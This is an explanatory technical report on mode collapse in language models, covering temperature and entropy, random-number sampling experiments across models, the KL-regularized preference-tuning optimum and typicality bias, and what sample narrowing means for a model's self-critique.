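# Mode collapse in language model reasoning and its effect on self-critique

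## How a model samples its reasoning, and what it means for the samples to collapse

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a question, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Two runs on the same question can therefore end in two different answers, and each of those answers is a sample. Developers usually go on training a model after it has learned to predict text, to make it helpful or good at mathematics, and this further training often makes the samples more alike. Mode collapse is the extreme of that process: the model's probability piles up on one answer, or a few, although the question has several good answers or the right one is uncertain. (In statistics the mode of a distribution is its most probable value.)

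This narrowing matters for the common practice of asking a model to check its own work. The check is a sample from the same model, so if nearly all the probability is on one answer, the check may well reach that answer too, which would make the model a poor critic of it.

### From scores to words

Models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score z_i for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

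p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the user can change. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it falls to 51%. In the limit as T approaches zero, the model always picks the top token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

Temperature widens or narrows the gaps between tokens' scores but never changes their order, which limits what it can repair. If training has pushed a token's score ten points below the top token's, that token comes up about once in 22,000 draws at T = 1. Doubling the temperature raises that to about once in 150, but it also makes every nonsensical token more likely.

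Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, in bits: H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. It is zero when one token has all the probability. In the example, it is 1.2 bits at T = 1 and 0.64 bits at T = 0.5. The maximum for three tokens is 1.58 bits, reached when all three are equally likely.

After drawing each token, the model appends it to the text and computes again. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the state at each step as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, so the choice of a token determines the next state. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step, p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × …, where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) applies this chain rule to models that write out their reasoning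 before they answer, treating the reasoning and the answer as one sequence.

### How one token commits the rest

The model cannot delete anything in that sequence. It can write that an earlier step was wrong, but the step stays in the text and affects the probability of every later token.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how much a single token can affect a model's final answer. They took an answer from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. At each token, they swapped in every alternative with at least 5% probability and had the model finish the text 30 times to estimate the odds of each final answer from that point. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress by her date of birth. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. Then the model wrote "Mia",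 and the odds collapsed onto Mia Sara, who was born on the same day of a different year.

The experiment covered only 30 questions per task. Abrupt changes appeared in none of the coin-flip questions but in 63% of the questions about joining the last letters of names. Still, a model's confidence late in an answer can be misleading. In the same example, the probability of the eventual result was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last, but that final probability depends on everything the model had already written, including the mistake.

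A model's reasoning can branch at tokens that look unimportant. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, working on a school mathematics problem about a birthday party. After the words "There are 4 friends" the model's first choice was a comma, and the solution that followed left out the birthday host. When the researchers damped the model's preference for frequent tokens, "invited" replaced the comma and the solution was correct. The paper presents this as an illustration and makes no causal claim about the token. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) finds three such decision points in one response from a model comparing financial figures, with high certainty almost everywhere else.

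If a model is nearly certain of most tokens, the variety of its answers depends on the few positions where it is uncertain. Training that sharpens the model's distribution only at those positions could remove most of the alternative answers while barely changing the average entropy per token.

### Wording, reasoning and answer

The probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that end in it, and mode collapse concerns this total. Concentrating probability on one answer is not a defect in itself, since a model that answers "4" to "2 + 2" every time is correct. But a model has collapsed if it names the same city every time a user asks for any city in Europe.

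No single answer shows whether a model has collapsed, so an observer has to draw many samples and compare them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a collapsed model's outputs can each score highly, because the loss is in the distribution and standard training measurements score outputs one at a time.

The term "mode collapse" comes from the image generators of the 2010s, which sometimes learned to produce a few convincing pictures over and over. It is easily confused with "model collapse", the loss of rare content in models trained on text that earlier models generated. The literature does not reliably distinguish the two, and *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) lists studies of model collapse under mode collapse. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) uses the term differently, for looping and declining variety within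 one long text. In this report, it always means sameness across samples.

Samples can have the same wording, line of reasoning or final answer, and they can match in one of these and differ in another. The line of reasoning is the hardest to compare. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions to a mathematics problem as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in technique, setup or viewpoint (coordinates versus classical geometry, for instance). Annotators with engineering degrees applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 80% of them, so the definition is usable but leaves some cases unclear.

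Common measures of text difference do worse. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, solutions A and B both use the discriminant of a quadratic and differ only in their algebra, while solution C uses a different method but shares B's notation. The standard metrics rated A and B further apart than B and C. Such metrics can therefore mistake rewording for variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that wording can grow more varied while the range of meanings narrows.

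A model's reasoning can also lack variety even when its answers are correct. The four models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) mostly reached the right final answers to competition problems but found fewer distinct valid strategies than a reference set of human solutions contained. Samples should agree on the answer to such problems, so the loss is in the reasoning. When a question has many valid answers, the concern is that the answers themselves will collapse, as in the title of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

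Researchers group samples with the same meaning into semantic clusters so that they can compare answers regardless of wording. If ten samples each read "Paris", "It is Paris" or "The capital is Paris", they form one cluster, and the entropy over clusters is zero however much the phrasing varies.

### The stages of training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Any later training is called post-training and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. Preference tuning comes next and uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's probabilities directly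 from the judged pairs.

Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem or runs its code, and the model receives a reward if the result is right. Olmo 3, an open family of models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, though some variants went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

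Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, which reduces the model's reward as its probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the model before that stage of training. For a model π and a reference π_ref, the penalty is Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), multiplied by a weight that the developers choose. The penalty discourages collapse but doesn't rule it out. If the reference model gave some answer one time in four, a model that always gives that answer incurs a penalty of ln 4, about 1.4 before weighting, and a large enough gain in reward will outweigh it.

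### What many samples can and cannot buy

Two measures show what variety is worth. The first is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model answers a given question correctly with probability p and the samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At p = 0.2, sixteen samples contain a right answer 97% of the time.

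The formula applies to each question separately, so a benchmark average can hide how much a model gains from extra samples. Suppose two models both score 50% on a test. The first has an even chance of getting each question right, while the second always gets the same half right and the other half wrong. With sixteen samples per question, the first model finds at least one right answer for more than 99.99% of the questions, while the second is still at 50%.

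Pass@k also assumes that someone can identify the right answer among the k samples. Majority voting (also known as self-consistency) avoids this by drawing several samples and returning the most frequent final answer. Its accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each, a vote over many samples will nearly always return the right one. If a single wrong answer has the full 60%, the vote will tend to return that answer instead, and drawing more samples makes this more likely.

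### The critic as another sample

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) studies self-critique in the strict sense, in which one model answers a question, examines its answer and revises it without tools, correct answers or human feedback. Each question then has one of four outcomes: a wrong answer becomes right or stays wrong, or a right answer becomes wrong or stays right.

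Two probabilities are enough to summarise these outcomes, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. One, which they call the confidence level (CL), is the chance that a right answer survives the re-check. The other, the critique score (CS), is the chance that the re-check puts a wrong answer right. Accuracy after one round is

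Acc₁ = Acc₀ × CL + (1 − Acc₀) × CS

A model that starts at 70% accuracy, keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 10% of its wrong ones ends at 69.5%. Its accuracy falls because it started with many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If it corrects 20% of its wrong answers, it ends at 72.5%.

The same equation can be applied to a single question. If the re-check ignores the first answer and solves the question afresh, the chance of ending up right is p whatever the first answer was, so CL and CS both equal p, and so does the new accuracy. Replacing one sample with another gains nothing on average. If the model has collapsed completely and the re-check always repeats the first answer, accuracy also stays the same. Accuracy can improve only if the model reacts differently to right and wrong answers. A critique is another sample from the same model, and it adds information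 only where its errors differ from those in the answer.

A serious objection to extending this to all self-critique is that the critic starts with a finished answer, and checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A logic puzzle that takes a long search to solve may take only a minute to verify, and Stav and colleagues saw their largest gains on puzzles of that kind. The advantage is less obvious for plain facts, because the model relies on the same memory to produce a fact and to check it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) defines this advantage as a measurable gap between how well a model verifies facts and how well it produces them.

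The critic's errors may also favor the model that wrote the answer, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) finds for models that judge their own wrong answers. Using a different model as the critic would not make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models agree substantially even when both are wrong.

### Why an error gets past the critic

A critique can miss an error for reasons unrelated to collapse. The simplest is that the model never learned the answer, so re-reading its guess will not supply it. Another is that the model can produce the right answer but does not do so in this case. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate these two cases by asking a question several times under a neutral prompt. They count the answer as missing if it never appears and as known if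 it appears every time, and then they change the prompt. Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but moved it to the Pacific when instructed to be factual and precise.

The remaining explanation, and the one the claim depends on, is that the model gives the wrong answer such a high probability that every sample repeats it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error. The paper applies the term only if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all match it in meaning.

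When a model repeats the same error across samples from one prompt, drawing more samples cannot show whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but fails to use it. Rephrasing the question sometimes can. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether any equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting brings out the right answer. If one does, the model had the knowledge, but if none does, it may still have it, because an untried paraphrase might have worked. The paper acknowledges that nobody can verify from outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge. Its count of apparently missing answers is therefore an upper limit on how many are actually missing.

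The explanations can also overlap. A model may repeat an error across samples because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) reports cases where models answer wrongly with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge, so these errors are recoverable in principle. Correcting a model that lacks a fact requires external evidence, such as a retrieved document or a test result, but if the model already has the fact, asking a different question may be enough.

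Even when a model repeats an error in every sample, the repetition does not show that post-training caused the error. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest it could be misconceptions common in the training data or biases from supervised training. If the base model already makes the error in every sample, later narrowing cannot have caused it. Attributing the error to post-training therefore requires testing the base model on the same questions and comparing the results.

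## Asking a model for a random number

Asking a model for a random number is a convenient test of mode collapse because the correct distribution is known. No single answer is correct, but every number should come up equally often. This holds for both a base model and its tuned version, so the two are easy to compare.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for a random integer from 1 to 100 in 200 separate requests at a temperature of 1. The model answered 42 in 78% of them and used only 15 different numbers. A fair generator would give 42 about twice in 200 draws and produce about 87 different numbers. When the range was 1 to 10, 97% of the model's answers were 7, and when it was asked to toss a coin, 85% were heads. When the prompt ruled out 42, GPT-4o never gave it, but its answers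 shifted to another number, with 37 making up 52% of them.

### When the prompt states the odds

People have favorite numbers too, and a model that learns from their writing might pick those up. A stricter test is to state the odds in the prompt. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. With the odds reversed, it answered B in all 200. Changing the odds changed only which answer the model repeated. They also asked it for 1 and 5 equally often and never for 2, 3 or 4. It avoided the three forbidden numbers but gave 1 every time.

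The paper measures such failures by total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P is the distribution of the model's answers and Q is the target. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two distributions have no answer in common. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, a model that always answers A has a distance of ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

Most of the paper's comparisons average this error over five targets: a uniform choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 choice and two uneven distributions over five options. A model that always gave the most likely answer, or one of the most likely in a tie, would average 0.54, and GPT-4o averaged 0.52.

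### Why a higher temperature does not help

Raising the temperature is the obvious remedy, and the scores behind the answers show why it fails. On the 70/30 prompt, GPT-4o's score for A was 14.75 points above its score for B. (The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms.) If the gap between two tokens is g, the softmax function gives

p_A / p_B = exp(g / T)

This ratio has to equal 0.7/0.3 to produce a 70/30 split, so T = g / ln(0.7/0.3). A gap of 14 nats therefore requires a temperature of 14/0.847, or about 16.5, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2. With that gap, B comes up about once in 1.2 million draws at T = 1 and once in 1,100 at T = 2.

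An interface with no temperature limit would not solve the problem. At T = 16.5, a nonsensical token 50 points below A would still have about 5% of A's probability, and tens of thousands of such tokens would together be far more likely than A and B. The right temperature also depends on the target. By the same formula, a three-way choice with odds of 50/30/20 would need a temperature of about 7, and one of the five-way targets would need at least 56.

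Stating the odds strengthened the model's bias toward A. Without them, A led B by 6.5 nats, so B would come up about once in 670 draws. Telling the model that B should come up 30% of the time more than doubled the gap in nats.

Changes to the prompt did little better. Jang and colleagues tried, among other things, telling the model its past answers, warning it about mode collapse by name, and showing it 20 examples in the right proportions, but the average error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. The most informative failure came from a standard programming method, in which the model writes down a random number between 0 and 1, then answers A if it is below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly every time, but all the numbers it wrote down were between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

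### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

GPT-4o did far better when asked for the whole distribution in a single call. Its average error fell to 0.03, whether it listed 20 answers in the right proportions or stated the probabilities for an ordinary program to sample from. The listed items came in nearly the same order each time, so the lists were not 20 random draws. When the researchers asked for a list of one, the model's answers collapsed again.

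Jang and colleagues describe this as a split between the model's knowledge and its behavior. The five targets are weak evidence for that, because the prompt already contained the distribution and stating it took little more than copying. Their survey experiment is better evidence. Some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents by describing a person in the prompt, asking a question, and repeating this for many people. The researchers did this with 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and 100 invented people per question. The combined answers missed the real distribution by 0.46 on average. Asking GPT-4o in a single call to estimate how the population would answer reduced the error to 0.22, although nothing in the prompt revealed the result.

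When the researchers modelled the people on Pew's actual respondents, the error was 0.48, so the invented people did not cause the larger error. The likely cause is that the model often repeats its answer. For 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Describing also had a lower error than sampling on the 25 questions that the model described worst (0.34 against 0.49), so ignorance of public opinion doesn't explain the gap either. Verbalized sampling, which prompts the model for several answers with their probabilities, makes the same kind of request as describing and did about equally well on these questions.

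This result complicates the claim that a collapsed model critiques its own answer poorly, because a request for a critique is also a different question and might bring out alternatives that resampling misses. In the surveys, varying the phrasing of each question and the order of its options had a similar effect, reducing the error from 0.46 to 0.36, while changing spacing and punctuation barely helped on a smaller set of questions. However, none of these experiments tested a critique, and the paper excludes factual recall. It is also easier to get a model to estimate how opinions vary than to admit that a particular answer is wrong.

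### Before and after tuning

To find out where the collapse comes from, Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average error on the five targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama-3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-v0.3 and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5. A model that always gave the most likely answer would also average 0.54. The one clear exception was the 70/30 choice, where the tuned Llama model had an error of 0.02, against 0.15 for its base model. The base models were not good samplers either, and each had an error of at least 0.30 on both uneven five-way targets.

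The base models saw three worked examples before each question, while the tuned models got only the question in chat format, so part of the difference could come from the prompt. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and added the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model in steps. Qwen2.5's error rose from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 1.25 times the difference. The prompt format therefore accounts for some of the original gap but not most of it. Extra training alone isn't the cause either, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further from the same base on a large body of text without instruction tuning, had an error of 0.17.

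OLMo-2, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 family, has a released version from each stage of training, which makes it possible to see when the error grew. The average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't prove what each method would do alone.

A larger error also isn't always a sign of narrowing, since a model can spread its probability over the wrong answers. A perfect sampler would give its top answer an average probability of 0.46 on these five targets. In the experiment with the weights, full tuning raised that probability from 0.59 to 0.85 in Qwen2.5, so its distribution was plainly too narrow. SFT raised it from 0.40 to only 0.48 in OLMo-2, so at least part of that model's error must come from misplaced probability.

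Mistral's error more than doubled, although its makers describe its tuning as supervised, without RLHF. This result bears on an older dispute about whether RLHF causes mode collapse. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a widely read LessWrong post by a researcher at the AI company Conjecture, drew on random-number experiments to describe the narrowing of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. The researcher blamed RLHF in the post's original title, then learned that OpenAI had not used it on this model and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given top marks.

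A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models with RLHF, and found cases where RLHF raised entropy above the base model's. However, the highly rated outputs used to fine-tune text-davinci-002 came from a mix of earlier models whose training OpenAI did not specify, so supervised fine-tuning could have copied collapse caused by RLHF. The correction also states that RLHF seems to cause collapse too. Mistral and OLMo-2 provide clearer evidence that sampling can get worse without RLHF.

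### Newer models

GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones differ widely. Jang and colleagues repeated the request for an integer from 1 to 100 with five others, again 200 times each:

| Model | Most frequent answer | Share of calls | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
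| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |

GPT-5.4 is much closer to a fair random number generator than GPT-4o, though it still isn't fair, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 has collapsed completely. All five newer models are still better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. When they listed answers in proportion, their errors were at most 0.05 on all five targets, but when they drew one answer per call, 21 of the 25 errors were above 0.20.

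Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 200 choices between equivalent options, half of them with images. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and divided the entropy of the answers by its maximum, so 1 means an even spread and 0 means the same answer every time. On the English text questions, the averages ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5, with GPT 5.1 at 0.60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on the image questions, at 0.07.

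The language of the prompt mattered almost as much as the model. Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.78 in English to 0.18 in Chinese. GPT 5.1's coin came up heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese, but in French and Spanish it landed on the same side at least 96% of the time. A model can look collapsed or healthy depending on the language of the question, which agrees with the effect of rewording in the survey experiment.

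Two of the paper's claims need caution. Its scores above 0.87 for most models on four-digit PINs, which it reports as near-perfect randomness, must come from some calculation other than its own formula. On that formula, 50 draws from 10,000 possibilities cannot score above 0.42, even if all 50 differ. Zheng and colleagues also argue that more capable models collapse more, but they base this on seven models from seven developers, which differ in many aspects of training as well as in capability. GPT-5.4 also collapses less than GPT-4o, which is evidence against the claim.

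The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so their figures do not cover models that reason before answering. GPT-4o's failure with the programming recipe suggests that reasoning alone may not be enough. A model that can run code can simply call a random-number generator.

### Models that vary too much

Collapse is not the only way to miss a target. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people by asking how often two independent answers to the same question match. For probabilities p_i, the chance of a match is

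C = Σ p_i²

If people split 70/30 between two answers, two of them agree 58% of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with itself every time, so the ratio of its agreement rate to theirs is 1/0.58, or 1.72. A ratio of 1 means the model varies as much as people do, and higher ratios mean it varies less.

The study covered four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models gave too narrow a range of answers, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B's ratio was close to 1. For programming problems, the researchers measured the structural similarity of two programs instead of exact matches. Qwen3.5-2B had a ratio of 0.74 and Qwen3.5-4B had 0.84, so both wrote more varied programs than the human programmers. The two Gemma models wrote less varied programs than the humans, one of them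 only slightly.

The programming result is weaker than the survey result. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so varied wrong solutions would add to a model's measured variety. Only 43% of Qwen3.5-2B's outputs and 14% of Qwen3.5-4B's were valid Python, and the comparison excludes the rest. The models also ran with different default settings. The finding shows that excess variety can occur under these conditions, but not that the Qwen models had a wider range of good solutions than people.

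Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the human answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio on every survey was within 10% of 1, and the programming ratios also moved toward 1 from both sides. Small amounts of data sometimes made the ratio worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey started close to 1 but rose to 2.22 before it recovered. A model that learns the human distribution closely enough must also learn its variety, because the difference between the model's and the people's chance of a match can never exceed the square root of the KL divergence between their distributions.

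Supervised fine-tuning can therefore restore variety or reduce it, depending on the examples. The survey data contained many people's answers to each question, in their natural proportions. Training that rewards a single preferred answer does not reward the model for keeping those proportions. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of samples instead, but they have not tested this.

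## Why preference tuning favours the most familiar answer

Preference tuning teaches a model which answers raters prefer, but not how often people would give each one. The training usually maximizes a reward minus a KL penalty. The ideal result has an exact formula, which can be used to calculate how much a slight preference among raters will narrow the model's distribution.

### The distribution that training aims for

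Let r(y) be the reward for an answer y, π_ref the reference model and β the weight of the KL penalty. Training adjusts the model π to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. The distribution that scores highest is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) contains a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this expression in place of r(y) in the objective leaves

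J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

To compare two answers, divide the formula for one by the formula for the other, which removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, and β is 0.02. The ratio is exp(0.1/0.02) = exp(5), or about 148, so the first answer ends up with 99.3% of the probability that the two share. At β = 0.1 it would have 73%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, do the same sum for β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, and the better answer comes out more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. (Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a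 value of β means little unless one also knows the scale of the rewards.)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof correctly shows that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. But that probability could be one in 10^43, which is too small for any user ever to see the answer.

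If the answers start out unequally likely, β determines which one ends up most likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the answer with a reward of 0.75 started out about 6.7 times as likely as the answer with a reward of 1.0. According to the formula, the higher-reward answer should become the likelier one only if β is below 0.132. The trained models did switch to that answer between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

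Two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are normal when a program marks each answer right or wrong. GX-Chen and colleagues count the preserved ratio as a second route to collapse, since a correct answer that was rare before training stays rare compared with the common one. This is a weaker claim than their title suggests, because in this case ideal training would keep the existing imbalance without making it worse. They call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so a lopsided reference model fails their test before any training.

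### A tie-breaker among good answers

Nothing so far favors familiar answers as such. A strange answer wins if its reward is high enough. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the rewards themselves lean toward the familiar, because people tend to like text that is easy to read and resembles what they have read before. They call this typicality bias and model it as

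r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and the base model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is. A positive α means that raters favor the more typical of two equally good answers. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The bias raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which increases the ratio between any two unequal probabilities. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Tuning without the bias would keep the 60/40 split, but the bias raises the ratio from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, making the split about 92/8. Among equally good answers, this is equivalent to sampling whole answers from the reference model at a temperature of one sixth.

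A less familiar answer can still become the more likely one if its true reward is high enough, but the bias increases the lead it needs. For the 40% answer to become as likely as the other, its true reward must be higher by (α + β) × ln 1.5, which is 0.24. Without the bias, a lead of 0.04 would be enough.

Zhang and colleagues have jokes and stories in mind, where many answers are about equally good. The same formula could apply to factual errors. If raters cannot tell a common misconception from the truth, they have no reason to rate it lower, and their preference for familiar text then favors whichever answer the base model found more likely. That would push a model toward the kind of repeated wrong answer that is hardest for it to catch. Zhang and colleagues did not test this inference from the formula.

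### How large the bias is

The researchers estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each response's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a logistic model that predicts which response got the higher helpfulness rating from the difference between those averages. The coefficient, which is the estimate of α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other got the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimate was slightly smaller, between 0.46 and 0.49.

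A cruder check covered four more preference datasets and five base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This check did not control for quality, so the result may only reflect good answers being more predictable than bad ones. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, so those labels are not direct evidence of human taste.

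The HelpSteer result is stronger, but equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A clearer or better organized response could deserve its higher rating and also be more probable under the base model, in which case α partly measures good writing.

The estimate of α also doesn't match the formula, because the researchers fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer. For a 100-token answer, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total, so at β = 0.1 the exponent is 1.06 instead of 6.7. The probability split between two equally good 100-token answers would then move only from 60/40 to about 61/39.

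The bias can still be harmful, because long answers can differ far more in typicality than a 60/40 split implies. In the HelpSteer pairs, an advantage of one standard deviation in typicality adds about 0.35 to the reward. At β = 0.1, ideal training would multiply the more typical answer's odds by exp(3.5), or about 33. There is good evidence that raters' choices lean toward typical text, and the effect is large enough to matter, but the fitted α should not be used directly in the exponent.

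### Why DPO has the same target

DPO trains no reward model, so it might seem to escape all this. It doesn't, because its starting point is the same optimum. RLHF commonly assumes that the chance of a rater preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference in reward, in the form that *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) sets out:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

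The proof above expressed the reward as β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. The constant cancels in the difference, which leaves

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β ln(π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)))

This equation contains only probabilities that the language model can compute. DPO puts the model being trained in place of π* and adjusts it until the equation predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO produces the same distribution as RLHF, including any typicality bias learned from the raters' choices.

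The equation also shows that a slight preference among raters can make the model strongly favour the familiar answer. In the 60/40 example with α = 0.5, the familiar answer has a reward advantage of 0.5 × ln 1.5, or 0.20, so raters would pick it 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, a model that fits those choices perfectly gives that answer 92% of the time.

### From the ideal optimum to trained models

All of this describes where training would end if it succeeded completely. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made an early measurement of how RLHF affects variety in practice in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarize Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF. From each version they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more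 alike than the SFT model's, both in word sequences and in meaning, which they measured with sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning). A third measure, which counts how often outputs contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike, as if the model favoured one style regardless of the post. The reward model alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers instead drew 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the selected summaries varied across posts at least as much as the SFT model's ordinary summaries on the first two measures.

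The RLHF model's outputs were less varied, but it wrote better summaries than the SFT model, including of news articles, which it had not trained on. The loss of variety may not extend to every task. In initial tests on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity, though they suspected that their measures work poorly on long outputs.

One of their results does not fit the theory. According to the formula, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which here was the more varied SFT model, so raising β should have preserved diversity. Instead, it lowered both the diversity and the quality of the summaries. Kirk and colleagues offer no explanation, but the result is a reason not to assume that the optimum describes any particular trained model.

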